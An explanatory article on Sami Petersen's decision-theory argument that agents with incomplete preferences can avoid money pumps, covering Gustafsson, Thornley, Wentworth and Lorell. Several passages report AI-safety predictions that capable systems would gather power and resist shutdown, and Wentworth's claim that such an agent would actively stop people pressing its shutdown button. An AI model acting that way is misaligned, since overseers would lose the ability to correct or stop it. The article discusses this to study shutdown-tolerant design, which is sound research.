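# Sami Petersen's argument that agents with incomplete preferences need not be exploitable

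## The money-pump case for complete preferences, up to mid-2023

Sami Petersen is an economist who has been a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, since 2025. He spent the summer of 2023 in SERI MATS, a training programme for AI alignment research. That August he published *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences: A Formal Statement*, which argues that an agent unable to rank all of its options can still avoid ever settling for something it foreseeably ranks below another option it could have had.

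Expected utility theory, the standard account of how an ideal agent chooses, assumes that the agent can rank all its options. An agent here is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. According to the money-pump argument, one of the main defences of the theory, agents who depart from it expose themselves to money pumps, which are sequences of choices that leave an agent with something it ranks below what it could have had. Writers on the risks of advanced AI used this argument to predict that capable systems would maximise expected utility, because such systems would not give up what they value for nothing. Many of these writers expected that a system maximising expected utility would gather power and resist shutdown.

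### A gap between two holidays

In an example from Seamus Bradley's *Pick the sugar*, someone is choosing between a safari and a scuba-diving trip. She prefers the safari if she ranks it at least as high as the scuba trip but not vice versa. She is indifferent if she ranks each at least as high as the other. The axiom of completeness requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. But seeing lions and seeing coral reefs are such different pleasures that she may rank neither trip at least as high as the other.

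Suppose the safari came with an extra $50 of spending money. If she had been indifferent between the two trips, she would now prefer the safari. If she still has no preference between the safari with $50 and the plain scuba trip, she has a preferential gap, a lack of preference that survives a small improvement or worsening of one of the options. The two trips are then incomparable for her. She will still book one, perhaps by tossing a coin, but that isn't evidence that she is indifferent.

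Without such a test, the distinction between indifference and a preferential gap would make no practical difference. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson points out that if an agent with complete preferences replaced every indifference with a gap, and nothing else changed, it would be no easier to exploit.

In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), Robert Aumann wrote that completeness was perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. He thought the other axioms also misdescribed real people, but he found completeness hard to accept even as an ideal. Someone may prefer a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75 per cent chance of coffee and a 25 per cent chance of tea, and reverse her preference when the odds are the other way round, without being willing to name the exact odds at which she would switch. Aumann saw no reason why rationality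 should require her to name them. He also showed that, without the axiom, there is still a utility function that gives a higher number to whatever the agent prefers, but a higher number no longer implies a preference, and more than one function will fit.

### Two money pumps

A is the safari, A+ is the safari plus $50, A- is the safari minus $50, and B is the scuba trip. The agent prefers A+ to A and A to A-, and B is incomparable to all three. The agent knows in advance every choice it will face.

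In the single-souring pump, which goes back to the philosopher Ruth Chang, the agent starts with A. At the first node it may keep A or swap it for B. If it swaps, it reaches a second node, where it may keep B or swap it for A-. If it swaps both times, it ends up with A-, although it could have kept A. Yet neither swap goes against its preferences, since it prefers neither A to B nor B to A-.

In the single-sweetening pump, the agent may take A at once or move on to a choice between B and A+. If it takes A, it has passed up A+, which it prefers to A. This step, too, seems reasonable, because the agent might pick B at the second node, and it does not prefer B to A. The agent misses a gain, but nobody takes anything from it.

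Both pumps are non-forcing. A pump is forcing when the agent's preferences require each losing step, and non-forcing when they only permit it. In the souring case, the agent could just as well keep A, or swap once and stay with B, which it does not rank below A. In the sweetening case, it could move on, since it ranks neither B nor A+ below A. The souring pump is also a poor way to make money because, as Gustafsson notes, the exploiter may end up having only traded B for A.

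### Gustafsson's forcing pump

Gustafsson therefore looks for a pump with no way out, and he finds it by asking where an agent that swaps twice goes wrong. He holds that an agent that saw the whole tree in advance is irrational if it ends up with A- when it could have kept A. The first of his three principles, Decision-Tree Separability, says that whether an option is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. Once the agent holds B, it can no longer reach A, so the second swap cannot be the mistake. The second principle says that an irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice, provided that nothing is wrong with the agent's beliefs and preferences, so the mistake must be the first swap. The third says that whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent in fact does later, so the first swap is a mistake even for an agent that would have stopped at B.

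What comes out is a rule of precaution. Faced with a choice between X and a node that offers X- or Y, where the agent does not prefer Y to X-, it must take X. An agent that follows this rule escapes the single-souring pump by keeping A. But the rule also makes it predictable, and Gustafsson builds a longer tree around the prediction. Let A-- be slightly worse than A-, and B- slightly worse than B, with the gap between the two kinds of holiday wide enough to absorb all these small differences. The agent holds A. Node 1 offers A-, node 2 offers A-- and node 3 offers B; by refusing an offer the agent moves to the next node, and at node 4 it picks between A and B-. Gustafsson reasons backwards:

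- At node 4, A and B- are incomparable, so the agent might pick either.
- At node 3, refusing B might lead to B-, and could not lead to anything the agent prefers to B. Precaution requires it to take B.
- At node 2 the effective choice is between A-- and B, which are incomparable, so it might take either.
- At node 1, refusing A- might lead to A--, and could not lead to anything the agent prefers to A-. Precaution requires it to take A-.

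This time the agent has to take the losing step, so it pays to exchange A for A-, although it could have refused three offers in a row and then picked A for free.

If the argument works, it secures one axiom of four. To maximise expected utility is to have a function u that gives each outcome a number, such that the agent ranks one gamble at least as high as another exactly when the probability-weighted average of u is at least as great. For gambles with finitely many outcomes, this follows from completeness together with three further axioms:

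- Transitivity: an agent that ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, ranks X at least as high as Z.
- Independence: an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a gamble on X or Z to a gamble on Y or Z at the same odds.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse.

Gustafsson offers money pumps for transitivity and independence, and something close to one for continuity. All of these arguments assume completeness, so as they stand they do not apply to an agent with preferential gaps. Such an agent cannot be an expected-utility maximiser, so much of Gustafsson's case depends on his money pump for completeness.

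### Two ways out

A defender of incomplete preferences can deny that the double swap is irrational. *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* argues for this by comparing two cases. In the first, the agent has turned down A+ for B and may now trade B for A. In the second, it has turned down a slightly improved B for A and may now trade A for B. Anyone who calls these trades irrational must say that reason favours B over A in the first case and A over B in the second, although the agent faces the same two options both times. Only the past differs, and treating a forgone option as a reason now is the sunk-cost fallacy. The agent may use its past to break the tie, but it need not. An agent that swaps twice is like the two players in a prisoner's dilemma, who each choose rationally but together do worse than they could have.

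This may be enough to answer a claim about rationality, but the agent still loses $50. It is a weak reply to the prediction about AI systems, because whoever builds a system that loses resources has a reason to correct that, even if the system is not at fault.

The other way out is to change how the agent chooses over time. Bradley's holiday puzzle, which he credits to the philosopher Brian Hedden, shows what such a change has to achieve. On Monday the traveller puts $50 into the box with the safari tickets or the box with the scuba tickets, and on Tuesday she takes one box. Suppose she puts the money with the safari tickets, then finds the safari with $50 and the scuba trip without it incomparable, and takes the scuba trip. She could have had the same trip with $50 by putting the money with the scuba tickets. Three claims conflict here: that preferences can be incomplete, that an agent may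 choose any option as long as it prefers no other available option, and that taking the box without the money is wrong.

Bradley gives up the second. He argues that when two options are incomparable, the traveller's preferences neither permit nor forbid either one, so she has to pick without a preference to guide her. Picking has its own rational standards. By putting the money with the safari, she commits herself to pick consistently later, even if she never plans to. Bradley gives a modest defence of why Monday's commitment should count on Tuesday: she has to pick somehow, nothing in her preferences counts against the safari, and a general policy of honouring such commitments has benefits.

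Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, proposed a similar policy for artificial agents. He mainly argued against a claim common in writing on AI safety, that theorems show every agent is liable to such losses unless it acts like an expected-utility maximiser. He found that none of the theorems people cite shows this. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, derives expected-utility maximisation from the four axioms and does not concern losses. The Complete Class Theorem does concern them, but it assumes that agents' preferences are already complete and transitive. That leaves money-pump arguments, which rely on premises that one can deny.

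Thornley denied that an advanced agent would ignore its past choices. It could follow a policy of never choosing anything it ranks below an option it has already turned down. In the single-souring pump, an agent that has given up A would then refuse A- and keep B. He also argued that this policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming and it can reason backwards from them. If the policy did force a bad choice, the agent would have turned down A and would now face C and D. The policy would forbid C because C is worse than A, and D would be worse than C. By transitivity, D would also be worse than A. But an agent with foresight would have kept A if both later options were worse.

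The policy violates Decision-Tree Separability, so the reasoning behind Gustafsson's forcing money pump does not apply to agents that follow it. Thornley added that Gustafsson uses the principle to say what rationality requires, whereas predicting the behaviour of machines would require the premise that advanced agents will in fact disregard options they have turned down, and agents with incomplete preferences have an obvious motive not to. One commenter was unpersuaded, thought completeness quite reasonable, and asked for a concrete case in which a powerful and economically useful system would lack it.

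The policy as Thornley first worded it also has a gap, because it depends only on which options the agent has already turned down. An agent that takes A at once in the single-sweetening pump has turned nothing down beforehand, so the policy does not stop it from missing A+.

### The pizza contract

Wentworth and Lorell (2023) targeted that weakness next. In *Why Not Subagents?*, they argued that an agent with gaps in its preferences has an incentive to remove them. Wentworth had earlier defended the opposite view. He had modelled incomplete preferences as a committee of subagents, each with complete preferences, who must all consent to a change, and he had seen no way to exploit such a committee. Another researcher talked him out of this view, and Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences to build AI systems that do not resist shutdown gave him a reason to write down the argument.

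Two people, John and David, have to share a pizza. Their utilities are as follows.

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David get, say, three chances to exchange their current pizza for a randomly drawn one, and either can veto an exchange that makes him worse off. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John ranks anchovy last and David ranks it first. One of them would therefore veto any exchange between anchovy and another topping, so as a pair they have no preference between anchovy and either of the other two. No utility function can represent the pair by treating "no preference" as a tie, because anchovy would have to tie with both mushroom and pepperoni. Mushroom would then tie with pepperoni, which they both prefer.

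The two vetoes can keep the pair stuck on mushroom when they could have reached pepperoni by way of anchovy. So before the offers begin, they sign a contract in which John gives up his veto on switching from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his on switching from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair now ranks all the toppings, from best to worst, as sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

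That contract may be unfair. If chances to move from anchovy to pepperoni come up far more often than chances to move from mushroom to anchovy, David loses more anchovy than he gains. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery in which John gives up his veto with probability p and David gives up his with probability q. The frequency of anchovy rises continuously with p and falls continuously with q. John and David start with both probabilities at 1. If they then get anchovy more often than they did without a contract, they lower p until the frequency matches; if they get it less often, they lower q instead. They end up with anchovy exactly as often as before, mushroom less often and pepperoni more often, so both are better off in expectation.

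They generalise from this. Preferences are strongly incomplete if there are two options, one better than the other, and a third that is incomparable to both. In that case, a lottery over contracts can shift probability from the worse option to the better one. Otherwise, the options fall into groups, with no preference between options in the same group and a strict order between groups, and each group's rank serves as its utility. A committee that keeps accepting improvements will therefore keep signing contracts until it is a utility maximiser.

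Wentworth and Lorell offered this as an intuitive sketch and acknowledged its weak points. It requires John and David to agree about which offers are likely. They also look ahead when they sign but not when they trade, which is odd, though less so if something external, such as a designer, evolution or machine training, fixes the preferences in advance.

In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley disputed that second point. Wentworth and Lorell had considered only one way to choose with incomplete preferences, a myopic veto rule, under which the agent refuses a trade whenever some subagent ranks the new option below the current one. That rule does fail in single-sweetening pumps such as the pizza case, where mushroom is A, anchovy is B and pepperoni is A+. Thornley proposed the Caprice Rule, which says that an agent should not make a sequence of trades if another available sequence leads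 to something that every subagent ranks at least as high and at least one ranks higher. The agent may choose freely among the remaining sequences. This fixes the flaw in his earlier policy, because the agent now also refuses to settle for less than it could get later. If John and David know that pepperoni will be on offer after anchovy, they accept the anchovy without needing a contract.

Petersen argued that an agent that foresees the later trades can follow the Caprice Rule, while one that doesn't will never learn that it missed A+, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. He granted that a far-sighted designer might complete a short-sighted agent's preferences, but this would not always reduce the risk of missing out. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In one, picking A means missing a later A+; in the other, picking B means missing a later B+. An agent that picks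 A with probability p misses out with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is. If the first situation has a probability of 0.6, always picking B lowers the risk to 0.4. The designer can lower it further only by giving the agent foresight, and the agent could then follow the Caprice Rule.

Wentworth replied that the real difficulty was that an agent can plan ahead and still not know which trades it will be offered, which small decision trees hide. Thornley answered that the agent can treat the unknown as a gamble. If there is an even chance that A+ will be offered after B, and the agent would then take it with probability r, moving on from A amounts to a gamble that yields A+ with probability 0.5r and B otherwise. If the agent prefers either A or this gamble to the other, it chooses the one it prefers; if it has no preference, neither choice is a losing one. Wentworth also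 observed that in all of Thornley's examples the agent is indifferent between keeping its preference gaps and closing them. This point is harder to dismiss, and Thornley conceded that the indifference was still a problem for him.

The Caprice Rule was then a few lines in a comment thread and had been tried on small decision trees. Petersen, who discussed his drafts with Thornley and Wentworth, spent that summer working out a similar rule and proving what it could do.

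## The choice rule of August 2023 and what it proves

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing money pump works on it, opportunistic if no non-forcing pump does, and invulnerable if it has both properties. An invulnerable agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Every opportunistic agent is also unexploitable, so Petersen mainly had to ensure that agents following his rule are opportunistic. To build the rule, he took a condition on preferences and a rule for single choices from earlier work and added his own extension to sequences of choices.

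### Preferences without cycles

The condition on preferences is weaker than transitivity, which can oblige an agent to rank two options that it would otherwise leave unranked. Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, gives the example of a teacher who knows her students' marks only roughly. (He is a philosopher at the London School of Economics, and not the Seamus Bradley of the holiday puzzle.)

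| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher counts one student as better at a subject only if that student's whole range lies above the other's. Ann is better than Bob at maths and their English ranges overlap, so the teacher ranks Ann above Bob. Carol is better than Bob at maths but worse at English, so the teacher ranks those two equal. Ann's and Carol's ranges overlap in both subjects, so the teacher leaves them unranked. Transitivity would require her to rank Ann above Carol. Richard Bradley thinks she may do so, but doesn't have to when she can hardly tell the two apart.

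But she may not rank Carol level with Ann, because the ranking would then run in a circle, with Ann above Bob, Bob level with Carol, and Carol level with Ann. Suzumura consistency, which the economist Kotaro Suzumura introduced in 1976, forbids such circles. X ≿ Y means that the agent ranks X at least as high as Y (a weak preference), and X ≻ Y means that it prefers X to Y (a strict preference). An agent is Suzumura consistent if, whenever X₁ ≿ X₂, X₂ ≿ X₃ and so on down to Xₙ, it does not have Xₙ ≻ X₁.

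A ranking is Suzumura consistent exactly when all its gaps can be filled, without reversing any preference, to give a complete and transitive ranking. A complete ranking has no gaps, so it meets this condition only if it is already transitive. Petersen used the condition so that his results would not depend on transitivity. They also hold for transitive preferences, because every transitive ranking is Suzumura consistent.

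### A rule for a single choice

The textbook rule is to choose an option that ranks at least as high as every alternative. Neither the safari nor the scuba trip meets this standard, so the rule leaves the traveller with no permissible holiday. Theorists who allow incomplete preferences therefore usually adopt maximality, which permits an option if the agent prefers no other available option to it.

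Suppose the teacher has one prize to give. Maximality excludes Bob, because she ranks Ann above him, but it permits both Ann and Carol. Richard Bradley objects that the teacher ranks Carol level with Bob, and options that an agent ranks level should be permissible together or not at all. His alternative, strong maximality, works by elimination. The teacher first strikes out everyone who ranks below someone else on the list. She then strikes out anyone level with a student she has already struck out, and repeats this step until nothing changes. Bob goes first, Carol follows and only Ann remains. If C(S) is the set of options that the agent may choose from S, the rule is:

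C(S) = {x in S : there are no y and z in S such that y ≻ z and a chain of indifferences within S links x to z}

An option counts as linked to itself, so the rule excludes everything that maximality excludes and sometimes more. If only Ann and Carol are on the list, either may have the prize. Adding Bob, who cannot win, rules out Carol.

Richard Bradley proves that the two rules permit the same options when preferences are transitive. He also proves that, for finite sets, strong maximality always leaves at least one permissible option if and only if preferences are Suzumura consistent. The traveller's preferences over the holidays A+, A, A- and B are transitive, so a holiday is strongly maximal exactly when the traveller prefers no other available holiday to it.

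### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen models sequences of choices as decision trees, adapting a formal definition that the economist Peter Hammond published in 1988. A tree has choice nodes, where the agent picks a branch; chance nodes, where events outside the agent's control determine the branch; and end points. A plan specifies which branch the agent will pick at every choice node it might reach. If the tree has no chance nodes, each plan leads to a single end point.

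Dynamic Strong Maximality, or DSM, permits a plan at a node if it meets two conditions:

- (a) The plan is strongly maximal among the plans available at that node.
- (b) No other plan that meets (a) was more choiceworthy than it at an earlier node.

In the single-souring pump, an agent that has swapped A for B chooses between B and A-. The two are incomparable, so both meet (a). To block the pump, A must still count against A-, even though the agent can no longer have A. It does count if (b) compares whether the two plans were acceptable in the earlier choice. At the first node, A ruled out A- but not B, so (b) now excludes A-. If "more choiceworthy" meant only that the agent preferred one plan to the other, (b) would exclude neither, and the agent could go on to lose $50.

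The agent may therefore keep A, or swap once and stay with B. In the single-sweetening pump, taking A at once fails condition (a), because the agent prefers the plan of moving on and taking A+. So it moves on, and may then take A+ or B, both of which were acceptable from the start. Condition (a) makes the agent look ahead, which Thornley's first policy did not do.

DSM also prevents exploitation in Gustafsson's longer money pump. The end points of that tree are A-, A--, B, A and B-, and only A and B are strongly maximal. A DSM agent refuses A- and A--. It then takes B, or refuses B and takes A at the last node. Gustafsson argued that the agent had to take B at node 3 because refusing might lead to B-. But a DSM agent that refuses B cannot end up with B-, because it prefers B, which was available earlier.

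Condition (b) never makes the agent act against its present preferences, because it only narrows down the plans that already meet (a). But it makes the agent's choice depend on options the agent can no longer reach, which violates Decision-Tree Separability. Someone who accepts that principle as a requirement of rationality will reject DSM for the same reason they reject Thornley's policy.

### Three ways to treat one's future choices

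The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains that a series of choices can serve a person's concerns badly even though each choice seems to serve them well. Theorists have not settled how an agent should deal with this, so Petersen considered three principles separately.

Imagine someone who wants to skip dessert tonight but will change her mind when she sees the menu. If she is naive, she goes to a restaurant that serves dessert, planning to skip it, but reconsiders at the table and orders it. If she is sophisticated, she predicts this and books a restaurant that serves no dessert. If she is resolute, she goes to the restaurant that serves dessert and skips it because that was her plan.

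Petersen stated six propositions, all for Suzumura consistent agents. None concerns resolute choice.

| Proposition | How the agent chooses | Further assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One step at a time, by strong maximality | Certainty | No forcing pump works |
| 2 | Naively, by DSM | Certainty | A plan is acceptable now exactly when it is acceptable later |
| 3 | Naively, by DSM | Stable preferences; plans valued by averaging over chances; probabilities independent of later plans | Same as 2, under uncertainty |
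| 4 | By sophisticated choice with strong maximality | None | No guarantee of opportunism |
| 5 | By sophisticated choice with DSM | Certainty | The agent reaches a strongly maximal end point |
| 6 | By sophisticated choice with DSM | Stable preferences; plans valued by averaging over chances | Same as 2, under uncertainty |

### Certainty

The first proposition does not assume that the agent has foresight. A forcing pump would have to use the agent's preferences to compel each step towards something it ranks below its starting point. Those preferences would form a cycle containing a strict preference, which Suzumura consistency rules out. But the proposition does not cover pumps that leave the agent more than one permissible option at some step, since these are non-forcing by definition. A short-sighted agent can therefore still go through the souring pump and lose $50. The proposition also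 does not refute Gustafsson's argument, because his longer pump is forcing only for an agent that accepts his rule of precaution.

Proposition 2 closes the gap for agents that look ahead because strong maximality satisfies a condition called Set Contraction. Under this condition, an option that is acceptable in a set stays acceptable in any subset that contains it. As the agent moves through the tree, it loses available plans and never gains any, so a plan that was acceptable at the start still meets (a) at every later node it passes through. It also meets (b), because no rival plan can have been better than acceptable.

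A plan that was unacceptable at the start may later meet (a), once the agent has lost the option that ruled it out. But if the agent has followed DSM so far, the acceptable plan that brought it to its current node is still available. Since that plan was acceptable at the start, (b) excludes the one that was not. An agent choosing naively by DSM can therefore reach every strongly maximal end point and no others. Petersen thought this result unsurprising under certainty.

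### Uncertainty

If the tree has chance nodes, the agent must compare gambles. Petersen used a theorem from Richard Bradley's 2017 book to represent an agent with preferential gaps by a set of pairs, each with a probability function and a function that scores outcomes by desirability. The agent ranks one option at least as high as another exactly when the first option scores at least as high under every pair. Petersen considered only precise beliefs, so all the pairs share one probability function and differ only in their scoring functions. Under each scoring function, a plan's score at a chance node is the average score of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

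For example, suppose one function gives the safari 10 and the scuba trip 0, another gives them 0 and 10, and losing $50 lowers the score by one point on both. If a fair coin lands heads, the traveller will choose between A and B-. If it lands tails, she will choose between A- and B. The two options in each pair are incomparable. But a plan to take B- after heads and A- after tails averages 4 on both functions, while taking A after heads and B after tails averages 5 on both. DSM therefore forbids the first plan from the outset. It permits a plan to take B- after heads and B after tails, which averages −0.5 on one function and 9.5 on the other. So after heads, she may take B- as part of one plan but not as part of another. For Proposition 3 to hold here, she has to judge the whole plan, including what she would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

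The proposition also assumes that the agent's ranking of plans stays the same from node to node, which excludes cases like the dessert. And it assumes that the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. Naive agents with complete preferences need this last assumption too, so it is not a disadvantage of incomplete preferences.

### Backward induction and its blind spot

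A sophisticated agent does not need that assumption. It reasons by backward induction, working out what it would choose at the last node, treating that choice as given, and moving back one node at a time. The method cannot continue if neither of two options at a node is better. In 1995 the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed a remedy called splitting. The agent divides the problem into cases, one for each option it might pick at that node, solves each case and compares the solutions. It then keeps to its plan as long as it has no positive reason to deviate.

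With strong maximality alone, splitting does not guarantee opportunism. Suppose the teacher can give Carol the prize today or wait and choose between Ann and Bob tomorrow. Working backwards, she eliminates Bob because she ranks Ann above him. She then compares Carol only with Ann, finds them unranked and may give Carol the prize. If she had compared all three at once, strong maximality would have excluded Carol, because Carol is level with Bob and Bob ranks below Ann.

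*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* traces the failure to these local comparisons and to strong maximality's violation of a condition called Set Expansion. Under this condition, if two options are both acceptable in a set and one remains acceptable when more options are added, the other must remain acceptable too. Ann and Carol are both acceptable as a pair, but Carol drops out when Bob joins them. DSM avoids the mistake because it compares Carol with every plan open to the teacher, including the one that ends with Bob. The problem would not arise if the teacher's preferences were transitive, since she would then rank Ann above Carol.

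Proposition 5 shows that DSM with backward induction and splitting reaches a strongly maximal end point under certainty. Proposition 6 extends the agreement between earlier and later judgments to uncertain cases, even when an event's probability depends on what the agent plans to do afterwards. In Sequential Transparent Newcomb, a problem devised by Brian Skyrms and Gerard Rothfus, a predictor decides what to put in a transparent box by forecasting what the agent will do when it sees the contents. The agent's plan therefore affects what it is likely to see, and the proposition still applies.

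### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen introduced resolute choice in 1990. Petersen observed that people working on AI alignment often discuss an informal version of it called "updatelessness". He gave no formal derivation of it. A resolute agent never carries out a plan that was inferior from an earlier point of view, so a preferential gap cannot lead it to carry out such a plan.

*Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) identifies psychological feasibility as the fundamental problem for resolute choice. It treats the decision-maker as a series of selves who cooperate by ruling out certain decisions in advance or by following earlier selves' recommendations, perhaps only up to a point. Gustafsson argues against resolute choice in a chapter of his book, but Petersen's propositions do not require agents to choose resolutely. A DSM agent remembers the options it has left behind,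 as a resolute agent does, but never has to carry out a plan against its present preferences.

### The journal version

In November 2023, Petersen gave an Oxford seminar on *Incomplete Preferences and Dynamic Consistency* (2023). By then he was describing the rule as a guarantee of dynamic consistency, which is the agreement between earlier and later judgments that his propositions establish. He referred readers of the August post to an updated paper for the exact statements and proofs, but left most of the post's main text unchanged.

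*Theory and Decision* later accepted Petersen's paper *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*. In the abstract on PhilPeople, he contrasts Aumann's rejection of completeness with the common view that rationality demands dynamic consistency. He writes that the two can conflict even in mundane decisions where preferences never change. He then characterises the most permissive dynamically consistent, preference-based choice rule for an agent whose preferences are incomplete but transitive.

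Unlike the post, the paper assumes transitivity, so strong maximality and ordinary maximality coincide and cases like the teacher's do not arise. The paper's other aim is to find a most permissive rule, one that forbids no more than it must to prevent losses, whereas the post showed only that one particular rule forbids enough. An agent could avoid every loss by always favouring safaris, but it would then behave as though it had no gap between the two kinds of holiday.

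Wentworth and Lorell had argued that preferential gaps lead agents to choose strategies that are worse by their own preferences. Under the assumptions of Petersen's propositions, following DSM is enough to avoid such losses, so preferential gaps do not make them inevitable. The propositions do not show that an AI system with incomplete preferences would follow DSM, or that training would produce one that did.

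## Whether such agents come to act as if their preferences were complete

After swapping A for B in the single-souring pump, a DSM agent refuses A-. Someone who saw only that refusal might conclude that the agent prefers B to A-, although it has no preference between the two. If every choice rules out later options in this way, then after enough choices the agent may behave just like one that had complete preferences from the start. Preferential gaps that no longer affected the agent's behavior would be of no use for Thornley's shutdown proposal.

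*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* calls this the trammelling concern, where "trammelling" means that repeated choice shrinks the set of permissible options. Petersen's answer depends on whether the agent foresees the choices it will face.

### Choices the agent foresees

Petersen wrote this part of the argument with Eric Chen. They start from Richard Bradley's distinction between the choices an agent's preferences permit, the choices they require and the choice the agent actually makes. For example, someone indifferent between two tins of soup takes one, but taking the other was just as permissible.

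In their example, a hungry and thirsty mule cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, an onlooker can predict where it will end up. The mule is carrying out a plan it picked arbitrarily from two permissible ones, and it has not come to prefer the hay.

They treat the souring pump the same way. An onlooker can predict that the agent will refuse A- after the first swap, but A- was never permissible, and the agent is only on its way to one of the two permissible outcomes. Any further choices it expects after B belong to the same tree. If it only thinks them possible, the tree has a chance node, and the agent's plan already covers what it will do there.

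Part of this follows from Proposition 2, under which the agent can still reach every strongly maximal end point. Petersen and Chen gave a conceptual argument, but no formal proof, for the further claim that an agent following a plan that leads to one of them isn't acting as if its preferences were complete. Most of the later dispute was about this claim.

### Choices the agent does not foresee

Petersen uses the term "unawareness" for cases where some options have never occurred to an agent and it assigns them no probability. The agent cannot consider such options before it acts, unlike the mule, which could consider both the hay and the water before it moved.

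Suppose the traveller chooses B over A, thinking the choice is final, and the travel agent then unexpectedly offers to exchange B for A-. If the traveller had foreseen the offer, she would have compared all three holidays at once and ruled out A-. Instead she has faced two separate choices, A or B and then B or A-, and in each choice taken alone, either option is permissible. If she treats the second choice as open, she may end up with A- after passing up A. If she has to keep B, she avoids that loss, but one of two incomparable options has become mandatory, which Petersen accepts is trammelling.

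Petersen still prefers to avoid the loss, so he extends DSM. Under the extended rule, global DSM, a plan must satisfy DSM in the newly discovered tree. It must also satisfy DSM from the agent's original starting point, with the new tree attached to the old one at the place the agent has reached. A therefore counts against A-, and the traveller keeps B. The rule ignores surprises on branches the agent did not take, because the agent can no longer reach them and counting them could leave it with no permissible option.

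Global DSM can't prevent every regret. In the single-sweetening pump, an agent that believes moving on leads only to B may take A, then learn that moving on would also have made A+ available. But an agent indifferent between A and B could make the same mistake, so Petersen attributes it to ignorance rather than to the preferential gap.

He then proves how far trammelling can go, but leaves trees with chance nodes for later work. Proposition 7 covers surprises that bring no new options. For example, after taking B, the traveller may discover that she can still exchange it for A. Both were permissible at the start and, by Set Contraction, both remain permissible, so no trammelling occurs.

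For surprises that do bring new options, Petersen assumes that preferences are transitive. Richard Bradley's example of the teacher shows why. She ranks Ann above Bob and Bob equal to Carol, but has no ranking between Ann and Carol. Suppose she considers only Ann and Carol, gives Carol the prize, and then learns she may transfer it to Bob but not to Ann. Judged against all three students, neither Carol nor Bob is acceptable. If her preferences were transitive, she would have ranked Ann above Carol and would not be in this position.

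By Proposition 8, if the agent's preferences are transitive, global DSM leaves the choice open whenever the available options are incomparable to one another and none of them ranks below anything else in those preferences. Proposition 9 applies when the options fall into groups and the agent can compare any two options in the same group but no two from different groups. The number of options that stay permissible is then at least the number of groups.

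Petersen explains the bound by writing each option as a pair (s, c). The agent can compare two options only if they have the same s, and it then prefers the one with the higher c. Let s be the kind of holiday and c the spending money included. Suppose the best possible offers of each kind are a safari with $100, a scuba trip with $80 and a mountain trek with $60. Past choices cannot rule out any of these, because the agent cannot have passed up anything better. All three are therefore permissible whenever they are offered together, however many choices came before.

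The guarantee protects only the best option of each kind. A traveller who has passed up a safari with $90 for a scuba trip must afterwards turn down any safari with less than $90 if she can keep the scuba trip. If better safaris seldom come up, she will usually behave as though she preferred scuba diving. The assumption about groups also excludes many ordinary preferences. For example, she may prefer a safari with an extra $10,000 to both a plain safari and a plain scuba trip, yet be unable to compare the two plain trips with each other. Her holidays then do not divide into groups, and Proposition 9 does not apply.

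### Trammelling at the start

In work with Lorell, John Wentworth had argued that a committee of subagents would sign contracts that complete its preferences. A couple of months after Petersen's post appeared, Wentworth objected in a comment that its definition of trammelling left out the real problem. As he understood DSM, the agent somehow picks a plan at the outset and then behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Nobody can tell beforehand which complete preferences these will be, but he did not see why that should matter. The rule seemed to him to move all the trammelling to time zero.

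Petersen replied with the example of an agent that chooses once from A, A+ and B, and takes B. This doesn't show that the agent prefers B to A+, because it might take A+ if it faced the same menu again. It doesn't show indifference either, since both might still be permissible after a small improvement to one of them. He argued that if taking one item from a menu doesn't complete an agent's preferences, picking one plan at the start doesn't either.

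Up to this point, Wentworth and Petersen disagree mainly about what "trammelling" means. Both accept that the agent will follow its plan predictably once it has one. Wentworth uses the term for any drift towards behaviour that fits complete preferences, while Petersen uses it only when permissible options disappear.

But Wentworth also concluded that if the agent settled on a plan in which nobody presses its shutdown button, it would actively prevent people from pressing it. Petersen agreed that having several permissible options would not be enough to rule this out. Thornley's proposal adds further conditions to rule it out, and requires several options to be permissible so that the agent does not mind how probability is spread among them.

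### Preferences that show in behaviour

Wentworth then restated his objection in terms of revealed preferences, the preferences an observer can infer from an agent's choices. These may differ from the preferences the designer feeds into DSM. For shutdown, he wanted a gap in the revealed preferences, so that the agent would never spend resources on getting the button pressed or keeping it unpressed, but would still spend them on better outcomes within either case. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser cannot behave this way over a sufficiently varied series of offers. Wentworth's main question was whether a capable DSM agent could.

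Petersen answered that choices rarely reveal what someone prefers. A person who picks A over B may prefer A, be indifferent or be unable to compare the two. Under uncertainty, the choice also depends on the person's beliefs, so an observer cannot infer preferences from the choice alone. But he accepted a version of Wentworth's point. Thornley had argued that, under certain conditions, useful agents with complete preferences cannot be willing to shut down. If so, an agent that is both useful and willing to shut down reveals a preferential gap. Petersen saw his results as grounds for optimism, but he had not yet worked out formally how an agent would behave if it followed DSM together with Thornley's other conditions.

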